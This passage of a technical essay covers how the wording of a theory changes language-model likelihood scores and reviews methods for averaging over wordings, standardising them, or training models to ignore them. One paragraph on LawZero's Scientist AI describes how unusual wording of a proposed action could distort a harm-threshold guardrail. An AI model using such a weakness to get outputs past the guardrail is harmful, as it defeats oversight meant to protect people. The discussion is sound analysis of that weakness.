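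Adding up the probabilities of the different reports would help there. For example, Tuesday's event could be reported in two ways, one with "nine" and one with "9 p.m." (The scores here are invented, like the others for the lamp.) After A1, the two reports score −9 and −13 nats, after A2 and A3 they score −13 and −9, and after any wording of B they both score −11. A's total is then −8.98 nats in every wording and B's is −10.31, which favours the timer by 3.8 to 1 without any averaging over wordings. Real scores won't agree this exactly, but it is worth adding up the obvious alternative reports before averaging over the theory's wordings, because this removes some of the disagreement that comes from how the report is worded.

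### Three averages of the lamp scores

With only the "nine" report scored, theory A has −9, −13 and −13 nats in its three wordings, and theory B has −11 in all three of its own. The arithmetic average is the mean of the probabilities. The geometric average is the exponential of the mean log-probability, so in nats it is the mean score. A third option is to use only the best-scoring wording.

| Method | A's score | B's score | Odds | Posterior of A |
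|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic average | −10.06 | −11 | 2.6 to 1 for A | 0.72 |
| Geometric average | −11.67 | −11 | 1.9 to 1 for B | 0.34 |
| Best wording | −9 | −11 | 7.4 to 1 for A | 0.88 |

*Calculated from the invented lamp scores, with equal priors.*

The arithmetic average is the mixture from the rule above. It treats the wordings as equally weighted rival readings of the theory, and gives the theory credit if any of them predicted the data. A1's probability is 55 times that of A2 or A3, so A1 supplies 96% of A's total.

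Using the geometric average assumes that each score is the theory's true log-likelihood plus an error that averages to zero. A wording that scores 4 nats too high then counts as much as one that scores 4 nats too low. The geometric average is also the average in log-odds described earlier as the consistent price for two forecasts.

Taking the highest score across wordings assumes that any lower score is due to poor wording. This would be reasonable if wording could only lower a score, but shared vocabulary can also raise one.

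The assumptions also affect the probabilities of outcomes that didn't happen. For example, one wording of the timer theory might give the lamp a 0.9 chance of turning off at nine, and another a 0.5 chance.

| Method | Off at nine | Not off at nine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic average | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Geometric average | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Best wording | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.40 |

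*Invented numbers.*

Only the arithmetic average gives probabilities that sum to 1. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, and two wordings of a theory give the first outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The geometric average lowers a theory's probabilities when its wordings disagree, here to 0.67 for the first outcome and 0.22 for the second. Dividing each by their total fixes this, raising 0.67 to 0.75, but it is impossible when the outcomes are all the sentences a model might write. The best-wording rule takes the highest probability for each outcome, which is 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second. These sum to 1.4, which gives the theory an unfair advantage over any rival whose wordings agree.

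If the scores are roughly normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ nats, the arithmetic average over a large set of wordings is about $\sigma^2/2$ nats above the geometric one. The gap is 1.3 nats when $\sigma$ is 1.6 and 4.5 nats when $\sigma$ is 3. The arithmetic average can therefore favor a theory over its rivals just because the theory's scores vary more from one wording to another.

For a posterior over theories, the arithmetic average is the better default because it is an actual probability of the data. In the lamp example, it also comes closest to the 3.8 to 1 from adding up both reports, though this proves little because the numbers are invented. The geometric average is a useful check, because when the two averages favor different theories, as they do here, the evidence isn't strong enough to choose one.

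### Mixing once or at every observation

With several observations, a researcher can mix the wordings once, over the whole dataset, or mix them afresh at each observation:

$$L_{\text{once}}=\log\frac1W\sum_w\prod_i p(d_i\mid w),\qquad L_{\text{each}}=\sum_i\log\frac1W\sum_w p(d_i\mid w).$$

The notation omits the template, and the observations are assumed to be independent given the wording. Mixing once means multiplying each wording's likelihoods across all the observations, then averaging the products over the $W$ wordings. The largest product soon dominates the sum. The log of the average is at most the best wording's total log-likelihood and at least that total minus $\log W$. With three wordings, the gap is at most 1.1 nats, however many observations there are, so as the data grow, mixing once becomes effectively the same as using the best wording. Mixing once is also equivalent to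 starting with equal weights on the wordings and updating them by Bayes' rule after each observation, which eventually puts nearly all the weight on the wording that predicted best.

Mixing at each observation resets the weights, so a poor wording keeps lowering the score. The table shows A's lead over B, assuming every new observation scores the same as the one about Tuesday.

| Observations | Mixed once | Mixed at each observation | Geometric average | Best wording |
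|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.9 | +0.9 | −0.7 | +2.0 |
| 3 | +4.9 | +2.8 | −2.0 | +6.0 |
| 10 | +18.9 | +9.4 | −6.7 | +20.0 |

*Log Bayes factor in nats, calculated from the invented lamp scores.*

The geometric average is the same whether we average before or after summing over observations, because the mean of the sums equals the sum of the means. After ten observations, one average gives near-certainty for A, while another gives odds of about 800 to 1 for B. The disagreement would probably be smaller if all ten reports were in a single prompt, since the model would learn from the first few that this author writes "nine".

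Mixing at each observation sometimes gives a higher score than mixing once. If one wording gives two observations probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the product is 0.09 for each wording, so mixing once also gives 0.09. Mixing at each observation gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Which average to take depends on whether the theory's meaning changes between observations. A theory means the same thing every night, so if we are unsure which wording captures it, mixing once is correct. Mixing at each observation would suit a theory whose reading really changed each time. When we mix once, however, the weights on the wordings may mostly reflect the model's preferences about vocabulary. A1 scores highest because it contains the word "nine", and the weights will shift towards it for that reason alone.

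Mixing once does less harm if every theory has wordings in the same styles. Each theory's average can then concentrate on the style that suits the reports, losing at most $\log W$ nats, and the advantage of the right style largely cancels. If only A has a wording in the right style, mixing once favors A more with every observation because of that style.

### Prompt ensembles and averaged answers

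Averaging over prompts is an established way to get better-calibrated probabilities for ordinary questions. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) describes one version, called Bayesian prompt ensembles. The model answers the same input under several prompts, and the final probability is an arithmetic average of the resulting probabilities, with learned weights. The same weights apply to every input, so this is mixing at each observation. Anyone using this method to compare theories should learn the weights on separate data where the right theory is known. Fitting them separately for each theory, on the data used for the comparison, would be close to choosing each theory's best wording.

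An arithmetic mixture also lets the researcher split the uncertainty in a prediction into two parts. The entropy $H$, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, obeys

$$H(\text{mixture})=\text{average }H\text{ of the wordings}+\text{disagreement between them}.$$

For the two wordings that gave 0.9 and 0.5, the mixture's entropy is 0.61 nats. The wordings' own entropies average 0.51 nats, so disagreement between the wordings adds the other 0.10. When most of the entropy comes from disagreement, it mainly reflects the choice of wording rather than uncertainty about the lamp.

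In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the arithmetic average on sampled answers. They assume that every phrasing of a question is equally likely and define the model's real answer distribution as the plain average over phrasings. They always sampled twelve answers per question, but varied how many paraphrases those answers came from. They measured AUROC, the chance that a correct answer shows less uncertainty than a wrong one, where a score of 50 is no better than guessing.

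| Model | TriviaQA, one phrasing | TriviaQA, six phrasings | Natural Questions, one phrasing | Natural Questions, six phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 83.5 | 86.4 | 69.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 79.2 | 83.6 | 68.1 | 73.1 |
| Llama 2-Base 7B | 87.5 | 88.1 | 77.8 | 77.9 |

*AUROC from Cox and colleagues, using the spread of the answers' meanings as the measure of uncertainty.*

Spreading twelve samples over more phrasings helped both chat-tuned models but did almost nothing for the base model, which had no further training as an assistant. Cox and colleagues conclude that the base model generalises well from strings to meanings and that later training damages this ability. Their figures partly contradict this conclusion. With two phrasings and six samples from each, about 17% of the variance would be between phrasings if phrasing had no effect. On TriviaQA, the share was 38%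 for the chat model and 34% for the base model. The base model was therefore also sensitive to phrasing, yet averaging didn't make its uncertainty more informative. AUROC depends only on how answers are ranked by uncertainty, so these results don't show that the averaged probabilities were the right size.

### Counting votes

When an interface returns only answers, a researcher can ask the question in several wordings and use the share of identical answers as the confidence. Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, did this with ten rephrasings of each multiple-choice question. They also gave a reason why votes might recover the model's hidden probability. Let $m$ be the model's average log-odds for its leading answer over the runner-up, and let rephrasing add noise $\varepsilon$. The model gives the leading answer whenever $m+\varepsilon>0$. If the noise follows a logistic distribution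 with scale $s$, the share of votes is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m/s}}.$$

When $s=1$, the vote share equals the probability whose log-odds are $m$. Since $m$ is a mean of log-odds, the votes then recover the geometric average. Yang and colleagues found that the noise was often close to logistic, but its scale matters as much as its shape. Votes from a model that is barely sensitive to wording will look overconfident. For example, if $m$ is 1, the model's probability is 0.73, but a scale of 0.25 gives a vote share of 0.98.

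In Yang and colleagues' experiments with Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, voting across reworded questions usually improved calibration but usually lowered accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions, Mistral's accuracy dropped from 74.2% to 60.2% when it answered longer, more elaborate versions of the questions. Its Brier score, where lower is better, hardly changed, going from 0.517 to 0.509. The baseline was also easy to beat because it gave every answer 100% confidence. In a fairer comparison, the models' own token probabilities had a lower Brier score than the votes in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, so someone who can read log-probabilities gains little by replacing them with votes.

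Voting also discards the size of each win. In the lamp example, A beats B in one of three wordings, so its vote share is 0.33 whether A1 leads by 2 nats or by 20.

### When averaging made the answers less stable

*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether averaging makes decisions steadier under rewording. Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the correct one at a chosen rate, here 90%. It sets a score cut-off using questions with known answers, then applies it to new questions. The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, provided the new questions resemble the old ones, but poor scores make the sets large.

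Xin and colleagues first train a small extra network, the proxy, to get better probabilities from the model's hidden states. They then combine the wordings in three ways. The mean score is 1 minus the arithmetic average of an answer's probabilities across wordings. The weighted score gives more weight to paraphrases whose internal representation is close to the original's. The worst-case score uses the wording under which the answer is least probable, the reverse of the best-wording rule.

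The test below used Qwen3-8B on five benchmarks with six options per question. The cut-off was set on the original questions and then applied to reworded ones.

| Probabilities | Wordings combined | Correct answer in the set | Average set size | Labels changed by rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | One | 91.4% | 2.89 | 0.356 |
| Model's own | Mean of six | 86.1% | 2.04 | 0.579 |
| Proxy | One | 90.0% | 1.36 | 0.203 |
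| Proxy | Mean of six | 89.8% | 1.33 | 0.171 |

*Results from Xin and colleagues. The last column counts the answers that enter or leave the set when a question is reworded.*

Averaging the model's own probabilities made the sets change more under rewording and pushed coverage below the promised 90%. The increase in changes may be partly because the sets built from single-wording probabilities had little room to change. On a dialogue benchmark, they held 5.7 of the six options on average. That does not explain the drop in coverage. Averaging the proxy's outputs helped a little, but most of the improvement came from the proxy itself.

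For theories, averaging over wordings can't fix a poor likelihood. Researchers also can't copy the proxy directly, because training it takes thousands of questions with known answers, and few of them have that many settled theory comparisons.

### Giving every answer its best wording

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for the best-wording rule in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* They trained English models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, then Spanish models of the same sizes on a machine translation of the same text. The two models in each pair should know the same things, so a gap between their scores on a translated benchmark suggests a fault in the measurement. The paper's method, ParaEval, uses another model to write five paraphrases of every answer option, right and wrong, and scores each option by whichever version has the highest log-probability.

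They compared this with adding up the probabilities of the versions and with averaging their log-likelihoods.

| Method | 1B, English | 1B, gap | 3B, English | 3B, gap | 8B, English | 8B, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording only | 72.3 | 2.3 | 46.9 | 1.9 | 54.4 | 0.8 |
| Best version | 70.5 | 0.3 | 48.3 | 0.5 | 56.7 | 0.5 |
| Sum over versions | 71.2 | 0.6 | 48.9 | 1.4 | 57.3 | 1.1 |
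| Mean log-likelihood | 67.2 | 4.8 | 45.4 | 6.0 | 52.3 | 4.1 |

*Accuracy in per cent and the English lead over Spanish in points, from Janeiro and colleagues. The 1B models took ARC-Easy and the larger ones ARC-Challenge.*

Averaging the log-likelihoods, which is equivalent to taking the geometric average of the likelihoods, did worst throughout, as the rule for the scored side predicts. The paraphrases here are wordings of an outcome, and an answer's score shouldn't fall because one of its paraphrases is unlikely. The paraphrasing prompt also asked for short, medium and long versions, and the long ones lower the mean log-likelihood. This result isn't evidence against using the geometric average for wordings of a theory, because the model never has to produce those wordings.

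Using the best version and summing over versions give fairly similar results. With six versions, the sum's log probability can exceed the best version's by at most $\log 6$, or 1.8 nats. The sum had slightly higher English accuracy at all three sizes, and the best version had the smaller gap. Janeiro and colleagues prefer the best version for that reason, and because they want to test whether a model has learned a fact in any form. That makes sense for an exam, but a Bayes factor needs the total probability of the outcome, which is the sum.

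Scoring each answer option by its best-scoring paraphrase helped wrong answers as well as right ones. For the English 1B model on ARC-Easy, it raised the log-likelihood of wrong options by 1.79 on average and of right options by 1.50. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points, with 102 questions going from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong. In one question that went from right to wrong, the correct answer, "the direction of the motion", scored −7.2. A wrong option about the amount of distance travelled during motion scored −20.8 as written and −4.4 when shortened to "distance traveled".

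Giving only the correct answers their best paraphrase raised accuracy from 72.3% to 79.9% for the 1B model and from 54.4% to 68.2% for the 8B model. A researcher who polishes the wording of a favourite theory but not its rivals gives that theory the same advantage, perhaps without noticing.

### How many wordings, and what they cost

For the geometric average, the spread of scores determines how many wordings are needed. If each theory's scores have a standard deviation of 1.6 nats across wordings, the difference between two theories' averages over $W$ wordings has a standard error of about $1.6\sqrt{2/W}$. That is 1.3 nats with three wordings, 0.7 with ten and 0.5 with twenty.

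The arithmetic average needs more, because a few high scores dominate it. The effective number of wordings is

$$W_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_w p_w\right)^2}{\sum_w p_w^2},$$

where $p_w$ is the probability of the data under wording $w$. If all the wordings score the same, this equals $W$. For theory A in the lamp example it is 1.07, so the "average" of three wordings is really one wording with a small penalty. It is worth reporting this number beside any arithmetic average. If it stays near 1 as wordings are added, the answer still hangs on whichever wording happened to score best.

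In published tests, most of the gain comes from the first few rewordings. Yang and colleagues got their best Brier scores with about five rephrasings, and using more lowered accuracy slightly, perhaps because some had lost the question's meaning. In a test by Xin and colleagues, going from two paraphrases to six changed the average set size from 1.92 to 1.88. The language gap in ParaEval kept shrinking for longer, from 2.3 points with the original wording alone to 0.5 with thirteen versions per answer. This makes sense because ParaEval keeps the maximum score, and any new version might score highest.

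Each extra wording of a theory requires another pass of the model over the data. ParaEval roughly tripled the amount of text to process, and the average running time for the 8B models rose from 23 to 55 seconds. When a model already has to generate several answers, spreading them over paraphrases adds only the work of writing the paraphrases, which makes the design of Cox and colleagues attractive.

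Nemani and colleagues trained a second model to reproduce a prompt ensemble's averaged predictions in a single pass. It ran 11 to 36 times faster than the ensemble on four text-classification tasks. This saves compute when the same task comes up thousands of times, but a researcher comparing five theories once would use far more compute to train the second model than to score the wordings.

### Errors that survive the average

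Averaging shrinks only the errors that differ between wordings. If $\sigma^2_{\text{shared}}$ is the variance of the error that all the wordings have in common, the variance of the averaged score is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{shared}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{W}.$$

If the error shared by all wordings has a standard deviation of 1 nat and the error specific to each wording has one of 1.6 nats, averaging over ten wordings leaves a total standard deviation of 1.12 nats, and averaging over a hundred leaves 1.01.

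Suppose the theory is that a worn timer turns the lamp off nine nights in ten, but the model was trained on so many manuals about reliable timers that it gives "off" a probability of 0.99 after any sentence containing the word "timer". On a night when the lamp stays on, that outcome should get a probability of 0.1 but gets 0.01. The theory's score is then 2.3 nats too low in every wording, and so is the average. Because the scores are identical, the spread across wordings doesn't reveal the error. Describing the device without the word "timer" might expose it, and so might using a model trained on different text.

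The set of wordings can also overrepresent one style. A2 and A3 both write the time in numerals, while A1 writes it in words. Counting each wording equally gives numerals two-thirds of the weight only because the researcher thought of two such wordings. If each style gets half the weight instead, A's geometric average becomes −11, which ties exactly with B, and A's lead under the arithmetic average grows from 2.6:1 to 3.8:1. The equal weights that Cox and colleagues assume have the same weakness. We have no data on how often people state a theory in each form, and a model asked for ten paraphrases will favour certain constructions.

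A bad paraphrase affects each method differently. Janeiro and colleagues checked a small sample of paraphrases by hand and found that one had changed "wind direction and amount of erosion" to "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The question asked for two terms, and the paraphrase was no longer a pair of terms. Under the geometric average, if one wording in ten scores 5 nats too high or too low, the result shifts by 0.5 nats. Under the arithmetic average or the best-wording rule, a bad wording that scores too low barely matters, but one that scores too high can decide the comparison, so the highest-scoring wording is the one to reread before trusting either method.

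## Rewriting every theory in a standard form, or training the model to ignore wording

Averaging scores over many wordings of a theory is meant to cancel the effects of wording. The alternative is to prevent those effects, either by rewriting every theory in a standard form or by training the model to ignore wording. Both methods can bring the spread of scores across wordings close to zero, but they don't remove errors that all the wordings share.

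### Filling in a form

A standard form can be a short list of fields that every theory has to fill. For the lamp, six are probably enough.

| Field | Timer | Last person out | Timer with holidays |
|---|---|---|---|
| What acts | timer | last person to leave the hall | timer |
| What it acts on | hall lamp | hall lamp | hall lamp |
| Direction | on to off | on to off | on to off |
| Time | 21:00 | on leaving | 21:00 |
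| Scope | every day | not stated | every day |
| Exceptions | none stated | none stated | public holidays |

*Invented examples.*

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the fields, the permitted words and the notation for times and quantities before scoring anything.
2. Have a person or a model fill in the fields from each wording, writing "not stated" wherever the wording leaves a matter open.
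3. Use ordinary code, not a language model, to turn the fields into a sentence.
4. Check that the sentence and the original wording entail each other, as for a paraphrase set.
5. Score only the generated sentence.

The "not stated" entries are important because they let a rewriter avoid adding claims to a theory. "Coffee drinking and poor sleep go together" leaves open which causes which. A rewriter who fills the direction field with "coffee reduces sleep" has added a claim that the theory's author may not hold and that will predict different data.

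A stricter standard form can restrict the vocabulary or express each theory as a short program instead of a sentence. Each option removes part of the wording problem, but the rest reappears elsewhere.

| Device | What it removes | Where the rest goes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields | Word order, voice, sentence structure | How the rewriter fills the fields |
| Restricted vocabulary | Synonyms, register, notation | The choice of permitted words |
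| Short program | The theory's wording, from the likelihood | The translation into code, and the prior |

Rewriting a theory in the standard form can also remove content. The form has no field for A2's claim that the timer cuts the power, so the rewritten A2 is identical to A1, although the two theories differ about what happens when someone presses the switch.

The choice of words is harder to get right. In the lamp example, A (the timer) scored −9 nats with its time in words and −13 with it in numerals, while B scored −11. A form that writes "nine" would put A ahead by 2 nats if it scores like A1, and one that writes "21:00" would put A behind by 2 if it scores like A3. The designer's choice of notation therefore decides the comparison, and the spread across wordings can't be used to detect this, because all three wordings of A now get the same score. Writing the observations in the form's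 notation doesn't make the form neutral, because the match favours any theory that mentions a time. It is safer to design two or three forms with different notation, score every theory in each, and report the spread across forms.

The model may also predict badly after text that looks like a filled-in questionnaire. To test for this, a researcher can take theories with known consequences, simulate data from each, and measure how far the right theory's score leads the others when the theories are written in plain prose and in the standard form. If the average lead falls from 6 nats in prose to 2 in the standard form, the scores reflect less of the evidence after the rewriting.

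If a language model fills in the fields, the result can still depend on the wording. Suppose the model always rewrites A1 into a form that scores −10, but rewrites A2 into that form only 90% of the time and into a faulty form that scores −14 the other 10%. The average gap between the wordings is 0.4 nats, but a researcher who rewrites each wording once will usually see no gap and occasionally see one of 4 nats. Rewriting each wording ten times and comparing the fields would catch a fault this common about 65% of the time, without any scoring.

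### A program beside the sentence

Translating a theory into a program makes it possible to compute the likelihood without having the language model read the theory. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) does this for Zendo, a game in which a player works out a hidden rule about coloured blocks by building arrangements and learning whether each one obeys it. GPT-4 Turbo proposes rules in English, GPT-3.5 translates each rule into code, and the code returns true or false for every arrangement.

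Two parameters then turn that answer into a probability. An arrangement obeys the hidden rule with probability $\delta$ if the program returns true, and $1-\varepsilon$ if it returns false. The priors for $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ centre on 0.7 and 0.9, which makes these probabilities 0.7 and 0.1. When an arrangement obeys the hidden rule, a proposed rule that predicted this gains $\ln 7$, or 1.9 nats, of log-likelihood over one that didn't. In the "hard" version both parameters equal 1, so one wrong prediction makes a rule's likelihood zero.

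The hard version predicted 6.55 of 8 test arrangements correctly on average, compared with 5.26 for people and 4.60 for a language model playing the game directly. With the noise parameters, the same method scored 5.35 but matched people's answers much better. So likelihoods from running code are good enough for useful inference, but the result depends heavily on the assumed noise, which a researcher has to choose.

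"There is a red block" and "At least one block is red" get the same likelihood if their programs return the same outputs on the data. But a translator could turn "one is blue", a rule in the paper's Zendo set, into a test for at least one blue block or a test for exactly one. The two programs give different outputs for any arrangement with two blue blocks, and under the hard version, a single such arrangement eliminates one of the readings. Rewording the rule as "exactly one is blue" avoids the ambiguity, so whether a theory is eliminated can still depend on the wording the translator was given.

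The method also standardises the data, describing each block by its colour, size, orientation, whether it is on the ground and which blocks it touches, and omitting exact positions. That suffices for the ten rules in the set, but no program could test a rule about distance. A restricted vocabulary can exclude theories in the same way, which is equivalent to giving them a prior of zero. An earlier formal language designed for Zendo cannot express "The majority of blocks is red", yet both people and the new model learned that rule 30% to 40% of the time.

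In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) define a hypothesis as an English description paired with a Python implementation. They apply this to Zendo, to rules that transform lists, and to number concepts such as "numbers ending in 3". In the list and number tasks, they initially assume a 1% chance that any example has the wrong label. Each example therefore favours a hypothesis whose program gets it right over one whose program gets it wrong by 99 to 1, or 4.6 nats.

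Some theories can't be written as code. In a shopping task, where the hypotheses are products and the evidence is a customer's answers to questions, Piriyakulkij and colleagues found that a Python program generally can't express whether a product fits an answer. They had a language model supply the likelihood instead, so wording can affect the scores again. They also concede that people find it hard to define even "chair" precisely. A theory about why a reform failed is probably also hard to define precisely, unlike a rule such as "numbers ending in 3".

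### The prior still counts words

In both papers the likelihood comes from the program, but the prior usually comes from the length of the sentence. For number concepts, Piriyakulkij and colleagues make it proportional to $e^{-\text{words}}$. Take two wordings of one rule:

- "Square numbers greater than twenty and less than ninety" (9 words)
- "Square numbers that are greater than twenty and also less than ninety" (12 words)

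A correct translation turns both wordings into the same program, so they have the same likelihood. The longer wording still has a prior about 20 times smaller (a factor of $e^3$), though priors that penalize length less reduce this gap.

| Prior proportional to | Used for | Penalty for 12 words against 9 | In nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e^{-\text{words}}$ | Number concepts (2026) | 20 times | 3.0 |
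| $1/\text{words}^2$ | Zendo (both papers) | 1.8 times | 0.6 |
| $1/\text{length}$ | List rules (2026) | 1.3 times | 0.3 |
| A constant | A machine that reacts to certain objects (2024) | None | 0 |

*Penalties calculated from the priors in the two papers, taking the length of a list rule in words.*

Under the exponential prior, five extra words lower a theory's score by 5 nats, more than getting one example wrong does. In the lamp example, A1 has 11 words and A2 has 14, so the same prior would widen the gap between them from 4 nats to 7.

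*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules* rejects an exponential prior for Zendo as too harsh, and reports that an inverse-square prior already leaves mostly short rules under consideration. In one run, the model kept "There must be a blue block" over longer rules that also fitted the data because it was shorter, and revised it only when an arrangement with a blue block broke the hidden rule. The prompts also ask for simple rules at the start, partly because short rules get higher priors. These choices are reasonable if short sentences express simple rules, but the square-number example shows that a sentence's length can be only loosely related to the simplicity of its rule.

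Calculating the prior after standardisation is better because a researcher can count the filled fields or measure the program's length, so words like "that are" and "also" don't affect the prior. Program length is still an imperfect measure, since one coder may write in one line what another writes in six, and there is no general method for finding the shortest program for a given job. For a short list of theories, equal priors are simpler and easier to defend.

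### Testing the translation into code or formal statements

These two papers evaluate accuracy and fit to human behaviour, but they don't test whether rewordings of one rule produce programs that behave alike, so they don't show how large the translation effect is. There is reason to expect one. A formal mathematics library already defines "prime", but a translator given "a number with no smaller factors except one" has to recognise the concept or define it again, which could introduce an error, such as counting 1 as prime.

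Translations into programs are easier to compare than translations into formal theorems. SemantEq, the proof-based test mentioned earlier, recognised only about two-thirds of equivalent pairs, so two translations it fails to match may still be equivalent. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always do the same thing, but a researcher who only needs two programs to agree on a finite set of outcomes can run both on every outcome and compare the answers.

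A test for a single theory could use ten wordings and translate each into a program five times, giving 50 programs. Of the possible pairs of programs, 100 come from the same wording and 1,125 from different wordings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 96% of the same-wording pairs behave identically and 88% of the others do. Translating the same wording twice would then give programs that behave differently 4% of the time, and rewording would add 8 percentage points. The most common behaviour among the 50 programs is a sensible choice for the theory's standard form, although it will be wrong if most of the wordings share an ambiguity.

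### A truth variable for every statement

LawZero, the research organisation behind the 2026 version of Scientist AI, wants to build a standard form into the training data. Bengio and colleagues begin with a set of statements, each a string that makes a true or false claim about the world. Each statement $s$ has its own variable $v_s$, which equals 1 if the claim is true. "Hello!" isn't a statement, but a sentence reporting that a certain person said hello is.

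A preparation stage then marks each training record as either a communication act or factual syntax. A communication act records that a particular source said something, with the venue and date. Factual syntax is for direct measurements, the outputs of computations, proven statements, and hypotheses whose truth the system has to infer. Most ordinary text becomes a communication act. For example, a claim by the Flat Earth Society is recorded as something the society said in 2025, and the claim itself becomes a hypothesis that the system will probably give almost no belief. For every record that someone asserted X, the training procedure has to include "X is true" among the hidden variables that might explain the assertion.

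This would help with wordings such as "deactivation", whose register hints at the kind of building the lamp is in. In this design, the model should draw that inference only from the communication act, because the factual version has no author whose word choice could be evidence about the lamp.

But the definitions don't make two wordings of a claim agree. A1 and A2 are different strings, so they name different variables, $v_1$ and $v_2$. The framework represents how the world works with causal models, which are programs that compute some variables from others. Any combination of truth values is possible unless it breaks the equations of a model that holds. So a world where A1 is true and A2 is false is possible unless the causal models rule it out. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the framework doesn't handle logical constraints natively and that the predictor has to learn when two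 programs are equivalent.

They expect agreement to come from compression. Each factual variable has to help explain a large body of evidence, including paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions, and one shared meaning explains that evidence more briefly than several separate ones. A variable with a deviant hidden meaning would take longer to describe, so it would have to shorten the description of the evidence by at least as much. This is plausible, and something like it may be why language models handle paraphrase as well as they do. But the paper gives only informal arguments for it, describes no working system, and specifies even the preparation stage only as a list of requirements.

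Probability theory does give a limit on the disagreement:

$$P(v_1=1)-P(v_2=1)=P(v_1=1,v_2=0)-P(v_1=0,v_2=1).$$

The probabilities of A1 and A2 can't differ by more than the probability that one is true and the other false. If the ideal posterior, which the predictor is supposed to approximate, gives a 2% chance of that, its probabilities for A1 and A2 are within 0.02 of each other. Around 0.5, a gap of 0.02 is only 0.08 nats of log-odds, but between 0.001 and 0.021 it is 3.1 nats. This matters because dangerous outcomes are mostly improbable and the proposed guardrail compares log-odds. It blocks an output if the predicted log-odds of harm from that output exceed the log-odds of harm from staying silent by more than a threshold. An awkward wording of the harm affects both log-odds, so its effect may cancel, but an awkward wording of the proposed action affects only one.

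The trained predictor will also differ from the ideal posterior. The accuracy argument assumes that, with more training, large errors become rare among the questions the system is likely to receive in use. A strangely worded question is by definition unlikely, so large errors could persist on such questions without contradicting the assumption. The paper acknowledges that a predictor might be overconfident on some rare queries, and it excludes adversarial queries from its scope.

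A designer could push the predictor more directly to treat paraphrases alike. The formal language includes "and" and "not", so one can query the predictor for the probability of "A1 and not A2", which should be close to zero if A2 is a true paraphrase of A1. Checked equivalences could also go into the training data as factual statements. The paper's requirements for the data don't include this, but it seems a natural addition. The system would then be told some of what the authors hope it will learn.

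### Training on many phrasings

A researcher can instead leave the theories as they are and change the model. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, compared several ways of doing this. Sadrieh trained four models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets, each with several human-written templates, and tested them on 11 datasets with kinds of task that were not in the training data.

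The simplest method mixes many templates into the training data. Another adds a penalty when the model's answer probabilities differ between two templates for the same example. A contrastive method trains the model to make its internal representations of one example more similar across templates and those of different examples less similar.

Sadrieh's own method changes how the model learns from each batch. Training works by computing a gradient, which gives the direction and amount by which to adjust each parameter. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two templates for the same examples pulled in opposite directions on 57% of the parameters, and averaging the gradients lost about a fifth of their size. A procedure called Prompt-TIES resolves the conflict in three steps:

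1. Set the smallest 20% of each template's gradient entries to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up what remains and take the sign of the total.
3. Average only the entries that have that sign.

If three templates change a parameter by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2, a plain average changes it by +0.2, while Prompt-TIES changes it by +0.4. A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops a random 20% of the entries and scales up the rest.

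Each generated answer was scored by its overlap with a reference answer. The main measure of success was how much this score varied across templates, counting only examples that the model could answer under at least one of them.

| Model | Parameters trained | Brittleness specific to the example | Effect of merging gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | All | 57% | Variance roughly halved, some accuracy lost |
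| Qwen3 0.6B | All | 66% | Variance roughly halved, accuracy among the best |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Small added set | 53% | No advantage |
| Qwen3 8B | Small added set | 41% | No advantage |

*Results from Sadrieh.*

The third column is the share of the variation that a fixed ranking of templates can't explain. If one template is right on the first of two examples and wrong on the second, and another template does the reverse, their averages are equal and the share is 100%. For theories, this share is the part of a template effect that doesn't cancel. It averaged 54%, so picking the best template overall would still leave about half of the problem.

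Sadrieh suggests that merging failed on the larger models because they were trained with LoRA, a common shortcut that trains added parameters, and LoRA updates don't line up well enough to combine entry by entry. The larger models also varied less to begin with. Plain shuffling gave the best accuracy on three of the four models. The consistency penalty did best on Llama 3.1 8B, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single template, which Sadrieh attributes to the learned consistency not carrying over to new tasks. With every method, the gap between the best and worst templates remained large, at 34% to 57% of average performance.

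None of these results measures a theory's score. The templates changed but the content of each example did not, whereas a theory's wording is part of its content. Sadrieh also reports a measure closer to a theory score, in which the model ranks the possible answers by log-likelihood. The gap between the best and worst templates was smaller on that measure, but a correct ranking depends only on whether the right answer comes first, whereas a posterior depends on how far ahead it is. Stable answers can also be wrong. In four of the six difficult examples that Sadrieh inspected, Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template, and in one of those four the answer was wrong.

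The same danger would affect a training penalty for theories such as

$$\bigl(\log p(D\mid w_1)-\log p(D\mid w_2)\bigr)^2,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are wordings of one theory. The easiest way for training to bring this to zero is to produce a model that ignores the theory. The penalty needs a counterweight that rewards different predictions from different theories.

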